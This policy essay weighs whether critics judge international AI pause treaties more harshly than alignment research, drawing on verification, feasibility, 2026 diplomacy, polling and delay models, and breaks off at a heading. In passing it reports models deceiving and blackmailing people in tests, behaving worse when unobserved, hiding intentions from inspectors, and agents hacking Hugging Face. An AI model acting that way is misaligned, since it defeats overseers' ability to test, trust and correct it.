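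Demanding perfect compliance is understandable when a single violation could be fatal, but most violations would fall far short of that. With 2025 algorithms, a secret cluster of 100 chips would have broken the agreement but needed over a century to train a model that matched the best ones. Inspectors have to catch the violations that matter early enough for someone to stop them, which is roughly how arms control negotiators have long judged verification.

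An imperfect treaty could also be useful by causing delay. The writer thinks a treaty that causes only a two-year delay isn't worth having. A commenter expected at least a decade, because a rogue state would have to hire the scientists, buy the chips and run the programme for years without anyone intervening. Scher and colleagues are closer to the writer's estimate. They guess that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in a couple of years, which is why they want to enforce it everywhere. The value of two years depends on what people could do with them, so those with the most confidence in alignment research should value the delay most.

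## The demand for evidence that governments will agree

When the AI Futures Project published Plan A, many critics thought governments would never sign it. Zvi put "America would never do it" and "China would never do it" near the top of his list of common criticisms, after the more basic one that superintelligence isn't coming soon. He answered both with "Not with that attitude" and told the critics to start working on an alternative if they were right.

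The answer is a bit glib, since attitude alone won't get Beijing to negotiate. But the critics are predicting what governments will choose to do, which is different from what they could do.

### Unlikely and infeasible

The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed that an action is feasible for someone if they would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if they tried. On this account, it is feasible for most healthy adults to learn to juggle three balls by next summer, though very few will, but it isn't feasible for them to pick the winning lottery numbers. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, who developed a similar account, distinguished hard constraints, such as the laws of physics, which rule a proposal out, from soft constraints, such as institutions and economic incentives, which make success less likely. People can sometimes loosen soft constraints over time.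 Political opposition to an AI treaty is a soft constraint.

The difference between the chance that a proposal will be tried and the chance that it would succeed if tried matters when people compare odds. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the American and Chinese governments will seriously try to halt work on superintelligence, and a 50% chance that they would succeed if they tried. The sceptic should then give a halt about a 5% chance. If the same sceptic gives alignment research a 50% chance, alignment research looks ten times more likely to succeed. But that 50% assumes that people will try, because hundreds of researchers are already working on alignment. If both proposals are tried, the sceptic's estimates give them the same chance of success.

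The 10% still matters to someone choosing a career. But treaty advocates are trying to raise it, so a sceptic who treats it as fixed has assumed that they will fail.

Whether a treaty is feasible also depends on who is trying to bring it about. The US and Chinese governments would have a fair chance of stopping the largest training runs if they tried, but a few thousand campaigners would first have to persuade those governments, which could be infeasible.

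### Stag hunts and deadlocks

Two LessWrong commenters ran into this ambiguity under a short post by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. One asked whether anyone had worked out or seriously debated the case that a global treaty to stop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) was infeasible. This commenter did not strongly claim that a treaty was feasible, and expected it to take a huge amount of work.

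The other commenter replied that nobody can discuss feasibility without context. Congress and the states could technically amend the Constitution to abolish the electoral college, but for someone who wants that to happen, it isn't really feasible. The commenter then sorted the players by which game from game theory each one thinks it is playing. In a stag hunt, for example, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and each is glad to cooperate if sure the others will.

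| The player sees | What the player wants most | What would bring the player into a pause |
|---|---|---|
| A stag hunt | Everybody stops | Confidence that the others will stop |
| A prisoner's dilemma | To race while the others stop, though a pause for all is better than a race | A treaty strong enough to prevent secret cheating |
| A deadlock | To race, even if everyone else would agree to stop | Other incentives, or a change of mind about AI |

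If every player saw a stag hunt and knew that the others did too, a pause would be trivial. If some saw a prisoner's dilemma, it would become a technical question about verification. The commenter guessed that the American government saw a deadlock and that the AI companies saw either a dilemma or a deadlock, and had no idea about China. (None of Grace's race games is a deadlock, because in them a race never leaves both players better off.)

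This let the commenter ask more precisely whether people who want a pause could get the American government out of deadlock and make it care enough to spend heavily on a treaty. The commenter thought this was probably infeasible for now, but conceded that they had no "rock solid case" and that nobody could ever really have one.

Their main evidence was about voters. They thought hostility to AI was "a mile wide and an inch deep", since AI did not appear among the country's most important problems in Gallup's polling. They also expected voters to punish any politician who badly damaged the economy to pause AI. The first commenter gave more weight to the growing number of senior people in AI and government who took the risk of extinction seriously, and doubted that voters would notice much economic damage if a government banned AGI but let everyone keep using existing chatbots.

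Another participant thought that people debating a treaty's wording were overlooking the hard part, which was political will. They expected political will to come from visible job losses and from AI systems that seem disturbingly human, but feared that it might come too late for anything as slow as a treaty. They guessed that people who acknowledge a risk from misaligned AI put it at around 10% or lower on average, and that this is too low to make most of them want a pause. They thought clearer arguments about the risk would help.

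The charge of double standards doesn't fit either sceptic very well. The one who described the three games said that as dictator of the world they would order a global pause, followed by closely regulated alignment research. They gave reasons for thinking a treaty unlikely and didn't ask anyone for proof. The charge would fit a critic who refused to support any work on a treaty until there was evidence that governments would sign, even though much of that evidence could only come from the work. Alignment funders don't make the equivalent demand, since they pay for experiments to find out whether an idea works.

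### What strategy writers ask of treaties and of alignment

Published essays are a better place to look for a double standard, because one author often discusses both subjects. Leopold Aschenbrenner spent a year on alignment research at OpenAI before publishing *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to superintelligence. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that once the American and Chinese governments believe in AGI enough to fear it, they will also realise that a lead of a few months could bring lasting military dominance.

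He compares this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be much less stable, because a small secret arsenal would be decisive. He thinks an AI treaty would be similarly unstable. This objection is stronger than a plain forecast that governments won't agree, because it concerns whether an agreement would last even if both governments wanted one. His other argument, that climate treaties have gone badly even though they are much easier than an AI treaty, is weaker. Countries did phase out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol, so the comparison depends on which treaties one picks.

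In *Superalignment*, another essay in the series, he is just as frank about alignment. He expects training on human ratings, the main method of the time, to break down once AIs do work that people can't judge. His "default plan" is to muddle through. Researchers would align the first somewhat superhuman AIs with a handful of promising techniques, then have millions of copies work out how to align far more capable ones, perhaps in less than a year. He calls this "in some sense a terrible plan" but thinks there may be no other. Yet he is "incredibly bullish" that the technical problem can be solved, and he wants a much bigger effort because the field is in a poor state.

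So when the odds are bad, he asks for more work on alignment but looks for alternatives to treaties. He has some reason to treat the two differently, since he could point to early experiments in which a small model partly succeeded in supervising a larger one, and he wanted very high confidence in alignment before each big step up in capability. But his own strategy also needs governments to agree. Once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China a deal that included a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which treaty advocates also cite. The charge of an isolated demand for rigor therefore holds in part. He has a real argument that an early treaty would be unstable, but he worries much less about whether a losing China would sign a later one, even though he fears it might resort to sabotage.

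His forecast may also influence the outcome. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his story of a national race is "performative", meaning that telling it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who thought that twentieth-century efforts to remove threats to all humanity failed because governments treated them as matters of national security. Unlike a prediction about physics, an influential strategist's claim to Washington that Beijing will never cooperate can make cooperation less likely. It is hard to say how much one essay did this.

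Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was even firmer than Aschenbrenner. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If all the democracies held back, he expected authoritarian countries to carry on, and he couldn't see how anyone would convince them to stop.

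Amodei is more hopeful about alignment. He describes training an AI as more art than science, and he acknowledges that models have deceived and blackmailed people in laboratory tests. One model behaved worse when researchers made it believe that nobody was testing it. Still, he thinks alignment research has a good chance of succeeding in time to matter. A LessWrong reader asked why he rejected "doomerism" about misalignment but not about a slowdown. The question is fair, because Amodei warns that neat arguments from first principles often fail to predict how AIs behave, and governments are hardly more predictable.

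He could answer that he has seen alignment methods improve but has seen no sign of a way to persuade China. That difference would justify calling a slowdown unlikely. But he doesn't usually treat political refusal as final. In the same essay, he complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even export controls on AI chips, yet he still campaigns for them. Export controls are easier because fewer governments have to agree, but that doesn't make a slowdown untenable.

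Anthropic took a softer line in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. The company expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said that a credible pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also promised research on the verification such a pause would need. The company said that one of the things it was least certain about was whether alignment would be solved if AIs started building their own successors. An Anthropic researcher had earlier written an internal memo on alignment and published a version of it as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

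In terms of the three games, Anthropic was describing a player that would join an agreement if verification were good. But several companies could sincerely hold this position and all keep racing, because each is waiting for the others. Scientific American reported that critics weren't convinced by the company's warning that AI could soon improve itself. An analysis on the website of Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the proposal would be viable only if both the United States and China took part. It also described the proposal as part of a longer strategy that includes Anthropic's defence work and policy advocacy. The analysis isn't a statement of Chinese government policy, but it suggests how an American company's offer to pause may look from China.

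Amodei changed his view of American politics within months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) he wrote that policymakers had become "unusually open" to forward-looking action. Much of the change came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments. He now wanted the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, but he still didn't propose a pact with China. Instead he wanted a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and gradually make membership attractive to everyone else. China might eventually join, but until then Beijing would have reason to see the coalition as hostile.

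### When too many things have to go right

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AIs for scheming, has said that he first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. On reflection, he decided that the problem was simply very hard and that this was the best plan anyone had. Another reader had the same first reaction but did not change their mind, and wanted more nimble plans.

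His first thought can be expressed as arithmetic. Plan A might need five steps to work, and so might the plan Aschenbrenner describes, in which AIs do most of the alignment research.

| Plan A | Automated alignment |
|---|---|
| The United States seeks a deal | Researchers align the first somewhat superhuman AIs |
| China agrees to it | People can tell whether the AIs' alignment research is any good |
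| Inspectors find nearly all the AI chips | Alignment research keeps up with capability research |
| The deal lasts for about ten years | The leading company delays its next model when the evidence is unclear |
| Researchers solve alignment in that time | Other developers use the method, or never catch up |

The five steps in Plan A probably aren't independent. Whatever frightened Washington enough to seek a deal would probably frighten Beijing too, and two frightened governments would try harder to find the chips and keep the deal going. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later step has an 80% chance once the first has succeeded, the plan's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20%. If the steps were independent and each had a 50% chance, it would be about 3%.

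The critic's estimate for each step could be right. If a later step has an 80% chance when the first succeeds and a 20% chance when it fails, its overall chance is still 50%. The difference between 3% and 20% comes entirely from how the steps are connected. The 80% is invented, and it looks too high for the last step, since frightened governments can't make alignment any easier. If that step stays at 50%, the total is about 13%.

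Treating the steps of automated alignment as independent also gives 3%, and linking them in the same way gives 20%. A critic who multiplies independent chances for the treaty but gives alignment a single optimistic number is making an isolated demand for rigor. Dividing any plan into more steps also makes it look worse. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

Correlation between steps raises the odds that every step in a chain succeeds, but it makes backups less useful. If three independent reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw one time in five, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. Three copies of one AI with the same miss rate might all miss it nearly 20% of the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns, among other things, that AIs that share weights (the numbers set during training), data and training methods may make more correlated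 mistakes than human researchers would. In the abstract on its website, AISI says that the plan could yield "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if none of the AIs were scheming. People might then deploy a misaligned superintelligence by accident.

Such a mistake could be final. A government that rejects a deal one year can accept it the next, at least until somebody builds a superintelligence. If the first step of Plan A had two independent chances of 50%, the 20% total would rise to about 31%. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks Plan A would still work fairly well if it were implemented partially or clumsily. He doesn't expect it to happen, but thinks something like it is worth pushing for. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the plan would work as written, but sees some hope in it because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades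 world leaders to shut development down.

Some of the alignment steps are also political. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no company had shown much willingness to make substantial sacrifices for safety, and his plan needs one to do so in the middle of a race. According to *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Greenblatt has estimated that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%. But his estimate assumes heavy investment in safety and political will for international coordination. Someone who cites it to argue for alignment research instead of a treaty is therefore also assuming that governments will cooperate.

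If any one step has almost no chance of succeeding, neither does the whole plan, and some critics of Plan A think China's agreement is such a step. One argued that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would never sign a deal that kept America ahead, and another added that America would insist on staying ahead. If they are right, no version of the deal is acceptable to both countries. Zvi agreed that finding one would be difficult at best, but answered that many deals looked impossible until there was enough pressure to make them, and that the lockdowns and huge cash payments of the Covid pandemic would also have seemed unthinkable beforehand. These examples are encouraging, but people are more likely to forget the many seemingly impossible deals that never happened.

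Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, noticed that some critics called Plan A naive about human coordination but didn't think it naive to assume that superintelligence would go well by default. He thought this position made complete sense for someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology, but no sense for someone who expects superintelligence by 2030. He wasn't sure which world he was in, and suspected that the choice might be between "naive and naive squared". His objection applies only to critics who share Plan A's forecast of superintelligence. The others don't believe in the danger, so they aren't applying a double standard.

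### What governments did in 2026

Senator Ted Cruz said that under no circumstances could America let China win the AI race, and Senator John Cornyn called it a race that America could not afford to lose. Such statements made it easy to argue in spring 2026 that America saw a deadlock, but neither senator was talking about whether both countries might stop.

The two governments were nevertheless talking by the autumn. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account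 was that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military AI* (2026) that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

These steps look a little like the first stages of the path MIRI sketched. But MIRI's opening declaration would include a specific promise about cyberattacks, and the Shenzhen talks produced no published promise. A government can say that humans should control AI and go on building it as fast as before. So the talks are decent evidence against the claim that the two countries will never discuss the subject, but weak evidence that either would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

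On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact would not include a halt or a slowdown, though disclosure and independent checks could make it easier to monitor one later.

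American voters seem more worried than their government. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls fit the first LessWrong commenter's point about the trend, and they make it harder to defend the claim that American voters would never accept a slowdown.

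It doesn't refute the other commenter, who said that the concern was shallow. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still vote on the price of petrol. American polls also don't reveal much about pressure on Beijing. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. If that is also true in China, its leaders have less public worry to respond to, though they may care more about their own control.

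Buterin has proposed that the two camps find out who is right by agreeing in advance on events that would make everyone more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an AI-assisted pandemic worse than Covid. Sceptics could accept because they expect none of these events, and worried people because they expect some of them. Zvi would love such a deal if it were credible, but he asks who would make it and why anyone would honour it, since people have passed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

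## Reasons for holding governance to a stricter standard

A critic who asks more of a treaty than of alignment research may have a good reason, and in that case the charge fails.

Critics put forward most of the proposed reasons for a stricter standard in September 2023, during a debate about pausing AI that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism ran on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would help.

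Part of the trouble was that people in the debate meant different things by a pause. Thousands had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but nobody in the debate defended that version. A "surgical" pause would come just before developers built dangerous AI and last only as long as their lead over less careful rivals. A "regulatory" pause would give governments time to set up an agency that approved new models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Others wanted a total stop, or no pause at all. An objection to one of these positions often doesn't apply to the others.

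### Coercion and the burden of proof

*AI pause will likely backfire*, by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, puts the burden of proof on supporters of a moratorium. She thought governments should impose one only if its benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks. Alignment research seems to need no such justification because it doesn't force anybody to do anything. A treaty would bind millions of people who never agreed to it, and the MIRI agreement would allow military force as a last resort.

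A commenter on another contribution to the debate defended this view with historical examples. Inventors were free to sell DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos until people saw the harm, and the Food and Drug Administration has required proof of safety only since 1938. The commenter thought waiting for public approval would be even worse. In almost every country in a 20-country survey, more people called genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite decades of studies in its favour.

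Others answered that builders and toy makers already have to show that their products are safe, and that it would be odd to excuse the people best able to check. One of them said that critics must first show that a kind of technology could be dangerous, and then each maker must show that its own product is safe. The same commenter argued that nobody should have had to wait for Hiroshima before asking the builders of nuclear weapons how they would prevent accidents. The first commenter found this sensible but thought it supported an agency that judged particular models, not a general pause. Another participant suspected that the difference was mostly wording, since a rule that forbids every new model until an agency approves it can stop as much work as a ban with exceptions for models that developers prove safe.

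Carlsmith applies the same principle to the companies. Before a private company takes a meaningful risk of killing everyone, he thinks it should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and have a neutral third party certify it. Building dangerous AI, like a treaty, imposes on people who never agreed to it, so someone who objects to a treaty because it is coercive has to explain why the risk to bystanders matters less.

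The burden of proof can also be too heavy for anyone to meet, in which case the side that bears it loses regardless of the evidence. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, doubted that developers could prove a new system safe within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. A LessWrong reader concluded that demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt amounts to a ban. But nobody can prove in advance that a treaty would work either, so demanding that proof would rule out a treaty.

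So coercion justifies strict demands when governments decide to bind people, but not as a condition for drafting a text or opening talks. Governments should have good evidence that the danger is serious, and their rules should restrict no more than they need to. Alexander pointed out that countries could start negotiating a pause and sign only if enough others agreed. Belrose was open to some regulation, and said in the comments that rules based on tests for dangerous capabilities sounded good to her.

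### How a halt could backfire

A bad treaty could leave the world worse off than no treaty. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed fourteen ways this could happen. If a pause comes too early, for example, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it.

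Belrose thought the most realistic pause would cover only some Western countries. She expected the researchers who cared least about safety to leave for other countries or work remotely for companies there. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* favours a slowdown but accepts a version of this objection. If only the United States paused, rogue AI might be just as dangerous but would come from Chinese models. This is a good argument against one country pausing alone, and it is the main reason both the MIRI agreement and Plan A include China.

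China could also join and cheat. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* answers that governments could detect some secret work by tracking chip sales, and that fewer people would try it once it was unprofitable. It expects that groups other than states would need at least ten years longer than the big companies to train a very capable AI, but that doesn't deal with a secret programme run by a great power.

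Carlsmith describes a harder version of the problem. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that doesn't compete with it. An international body might have staff who are Chinese or secretly working for China, so the United States would assume that any algorithm it disclosed would reach Beijing and could be used in a secret Chinese programme. The two countries could share everything, but the one in the lead would lose its advantage, and if they approved nothing instead, the halt would have no way to end. Alignment research has no difficulty quite like this, so governance proposals should have to include a way to handle it.

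Another concern is that hardware would keep improving during a pause. The computing power that a given sum buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Belrose calculated that if this continued, hardware would be 16 times better after a ten-year pause and 256 times better after twenty years. Developers could use all of that improvement, known as a compute overhang, at once when the pause ended, and AI might then advance too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. The remedy is to restrict hardware as well, but Belrose thought this would be much harder politically because so many other industries use the same chips.

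Several items on Bostrom's list describe a pause that failed, as one critic complained, but they still count against attempting a pause if a failed one is worse than none. Belrose had already distinguished the pause that advocates would impose if they could from the one that real governments would adopt, and an honest case for a treaty has to address the second.

### A pause that never ends

Barnett worried that a pause could last too long. He put the chance at between 10% and 50% that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. Temporary bans sometimes last. Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty. But the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA soon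 ended.

Barnett also thought that a long ban would need something close to a world government. As computers get cheaper, more and more people could train a dangerous AI, and the police would have to watch them all. Alexander found this fear silly because treaties usually fail when nobody signs them or they don't work. He admitted, though, that people a century ago would have been surprised by how close California has come to banning new houses. Barnett replied that a ban on AI, unlike California's restrictions, can't have exceptions, because a single country that allowed AI would be enough to defeat the ban.

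Some critics say both that a pause would collapse and that it would last forever. A critic can consistently be unsure which would happen, and Belrose said openly that she had two independent objections. But the two probabilities can't total more than 100%, so someone who thinks a pause has a 70% chance of collapsing within a few years can give a permanent pause at most a 30% chance.

Delay does harm even if it ends on time, because people keep dying of other causes and the world stays exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for a condition that would be fatal if untreated. A simple model shows how much a year of delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Let *r*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, *r*₁ the risk if they build it in a year, and *h* the chance that something else proves fatal in the meantime.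 Building now succeeds with probability 1 − *r*₀, and waiting succeeds with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*₁). Waiting is better if *r*₀ − *r*₁ is greater than *h*(1 − *r*₁).

Carlsmith and Bostrom use different figures for *h*. If the risk from building now is 20%, a year's wait has to lower it by at least this much:

| What the year of delay puts at risk | Yearly chance of losing it | Fall in AI risk needed |
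|---|---|---|
| Civilisation, from causes other than AI (Carlsmith) | 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |
| An average person's life (Carlsmith) | 0.75% | 0.6 percentage points |
| An average person's life (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 2.1 percentage points |

The model is crude, since it assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove all the other dangers and counts only surviving to see it. Still, it sets a much lower bar than proof that a halt would work. Carlsmith thinks a few years of delay would easily meet it, and perhaps many more would too. Bostrom, who considers only people now alive, usually finds that the best pause lasts months or a few years and comes at a late stage, when researchers can study the system itself.

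Both would therefore end a pause once safety research slowed enough, but some advocates want much stricter conditions, such as a formal proof of safety. Governments might also fail to end a pause when research slows. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who always means to get into the cold water, but not just yet. Barnett's fear justifies asking for regular reviews and an expiry date, so that a halt would end unless governments renewed it.

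### How alignment research fares on the same count

Alignment research can backfire too. Training on human feedback, for instance, helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers now want to slow. Belrose thought alignment and capabilities were "almost inseparable", and took this as a reason not to pause capabilities. But if she is right, most alignment research also brings dangerous AI closer, so anyone who rejects treaties because they might do harm should worry about the research too.

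Safety research can also give people false confidence. When Belrose cited the good behaviour of language models as a sign of progress, several readers replied that training might only teach a model to say nice things to the people who control it. Belrose didn't accept this, but she argued that too much training against manipulation could backfire by leading an AI to treat its users as enemies. She therefore isn't a good example of someone who worries about backfiring only in governance.

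Funders are a slightly better example, since Open Philanthropy asked all its governance applicants how their work might do harm but had no such general rule for technical applicants. Because governance work could backfire, it is reasonable to ask that question, and to ask treaty advocates for specific answers about overhangs and secret programmes, but not to ask such questions only of people working on governance.

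A treaty could do much more harm than a single alignment paper because it could change every country's policy at once. But this difference in scale is a reason to compare a treaty with an equally large decision, such as building a superintelligence with whatever alignment methods exist at the time.

### Conditional pauses and slowdowns

Belrose's first objection to a pause was that researchers would have nothing better than GPT-4 to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she argued, the field had produced mostly theory about AI systems that turned out to be quite different from what it had expected. Alexander asked a few alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. The objection has become weaker since 2023, because a halt now would leave researchers with much more capable models, but it would apply again if they ran out of things to learn from those.

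In the same debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company proposed getting around this problem by having developers pause only when a model reached a set level in tests of dangerous abilities. For example, they might stop when a model could do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without help, with 80% reliability. They could resume once they had shown that the danger wouldn't arise. The researcher argued that this would give safety teams better models to study and win far more support, since few people want to build a system that tests show to be very dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes a similar scheme in which other developers also pause related work when one company's model fails its tests.

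A conditional pause still needs institutions that can impose it. One reader replied that climate treaties take a decade or more to negotiate, so governments that wait for the warning before negotiating will start too late. Governments could meet this objection by negotiating the conditions now.

The anonymous researcher also thought that campaigning for a pause could do harm. In their view, the best alignment work happens inside AI companies, and public pressure could make the companies replace it with work that looks good. This worry is reasonable, because much of the best work is technical and hard to explain. But it applies to public campaigns, and hardly at all to officials quietly drafting an agreement.

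The researcher isn't a sceptic about governance in general. They tentatively rated a permanent global ban, perhaps with one closely monitored government project, as the best option on their list, but set it aside because almost everyone agreed it was unrealistic. This is the habit Grace had complained about, although the researcher did go on to support another governance proposal.

In 2026 a LessWrong writer argued for slowing AI down instead of pausing it, so that progress like that made in 2025 would take 5 to 10 years. Under this proposal, governments could start at once without guessing the last safe moment, and they wouldn't have to decide when to stop, because the slowdown would continue until superintelligence arrived. Researchers would keep getting slightly better models to study.

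Readers weren't persuaded this avoided the difficulties. One pointed out that governments could always lift a pause if alignment research got stuck. The same reader thought that if nobody can tell when it is safe to end a pause, nobody can tell whether it is safe to keep scaling, and that choosing the right speed is as hard as choosing the right date. A pause is also simpler to enforce. Another reader wanted progress in steps, with a halt at each one until scientists broadly agreed that they understood the most powerful existing models. Carlsmith prefers a similar form of restraint, in which developers would have to meet a standard before each new level. The standard could change if secret projects were catching up.

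The reader's point about scaling seems right, and it removes one common reason for holding a pause to a stricter standard. The remaining reason is the worry among Plan A's supporters that any agreement will break down, and the case for a slowdown depends mostly on that forecast.

### Whether partial success is worth anything

Alignment researchers can make progress a little at a time, while a treaty is often said to be worthless unless nearly everyone complies. The evidence about algorithms that critics use for this argument actually points to something more gradual. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leading developers stopped completely and outsiders kept improving at that rate, the outsiders would catch up after roughly these times:

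| Outsiders' computing power, as a share of the leaders' | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |
| 0.1% | 50 months | 80 months | 140 months |

These figures assume that the outsiders start with the leaders' methods and never get more chips. The first assumption makes the figures too pessimistic, and the second makes them too optimistic. Even so, in these figures each tenfold cut in the outsiders' computing power adds about the same amount of time, and there is no threshold below which a treaty suddenly becomes useless. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably gain at least a few years by controlling chips, and that the first years would be the most valuable for research, but he is much more doubtful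 about gaining decades.

Manheim made a similar point about treaties in general during the debate. He thought most of them do some good without achieving exactly what their drafters wanted. Greenblatt, whom Zvi quotes, goes further in explaining why Plan A could survive partial implementation. He thinks verification and very strong transparency would be enough to go pretty far, and that a badly implemented version could develop into a better one.

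The best opposing argument comes from someone who would like a pause. Holden Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy and wrote *We're Not Ready* (2023) while he was promoting policies under which AI companies commit in advance to pausing if their models become too dangerous. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built very powerful AI soon. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop improving general AI, better training methods and the most useful hardware, perhaps for decades with occasional small steps forward. (He disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic and that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

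But he was unsure about a partial pause, which could be worse than none in some cases. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and buy chips, and progress could then be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. If the rules were full of loopholes, careful people might stop while careless ones carried on.

He thought an American law against training runs larger than those of the day would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put a limit on the risk, even with weak enforcement, no international agreement and no limits on hardware. He thought it would be bad to have an executive order with patchy enforcement that the next president would probably cancel. He had little confidence in either judgement, but the comparison suggests that he cares more about lasting political support than complete coverage,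 a standard a real treaty could meet.

Partial success at alignment can also do harm. Belrose's post quotes Yudkowsky's view that people have to get very powerful AI right on "the first sufficiently-critical try". If so, a company might release a system it would otherwise have held back because it has an alignment method that works 95% of the time. People who share Yudkowsky's view therefore can't say that every bit of alignment helps, while those who reject it expect to learn from mistakes and should allow governments to do the same.

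International AI governance may only partly succeed, which justifies one extra demand on its advocates. They should say what would happen if only some countries joined, or if the rules covered chips but not algorithms. The possibility of partial success is not a reason to reject every treaty that falls short of universal compliance.

### Quick results and what they show

Alignment researchers can learn something from an experiment within a week or so, while diplomats may negotiate for years before they find out whether an idea works. By then, the person who proposed it may have changed jobs. Belrose considered quick feedback essential because nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt. She also thought AI should be easier to correct than a child or a pet, because researchers can read and adjust every number inside it.

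Faster feedback is a good reason to expect faster progress, but that progress is on the right problem only if results from today's models apply to superintelligence. One reader asked Belrose what would follow if AI became dangerous for reasons not present in current systems. She replied that people need some reason to expect a completely new danger, since otherwise anyone could invent one.

Another participant asked what to do with a claim that nobody could test, and whether believing it would mean pausing forever. Someone replied that people should weigh the expected benefit of a test against its risk, and that building a superintelligence to find out whether it is deceptive looks like a bad bet. The first person suggested trying harder to find safe tests, warning that otherwise people with different hunches could only campaign against each other. That seems like good advice, and the experiments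 with planted backdoors are an attempt to follow it.

In 2023 Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned than it already was. OpenAI's agents later hacked Hugging Face, so good behaviour in an early chatbot didn't guarantee good behaviour in later agents. A LessWrong commenter then asked whether several more years of experiments on GPT-4o could have produced methods to prevent the hack, and didn't know. The commenter thought that if alignment work on one model carries over to the next, a pause gives researchers more time to do that work, and that otherwise people are in terrible trouble with or without a pause.

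A funder can reasonably prefer a project that will soon show whether it is failing, and can ask governance projects for early tests too, such as a trial inspection of one data centre. But it would be a mistake to infer from a good record on current models that success with superintelligence is likely, and then compare that estimate with a pessimistic forecast about treaties. Superintelligence may be a different kind of system from current models, whereas diplomats negotiate with the same kind of governments that will have to keep the agreement.

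### Who can act

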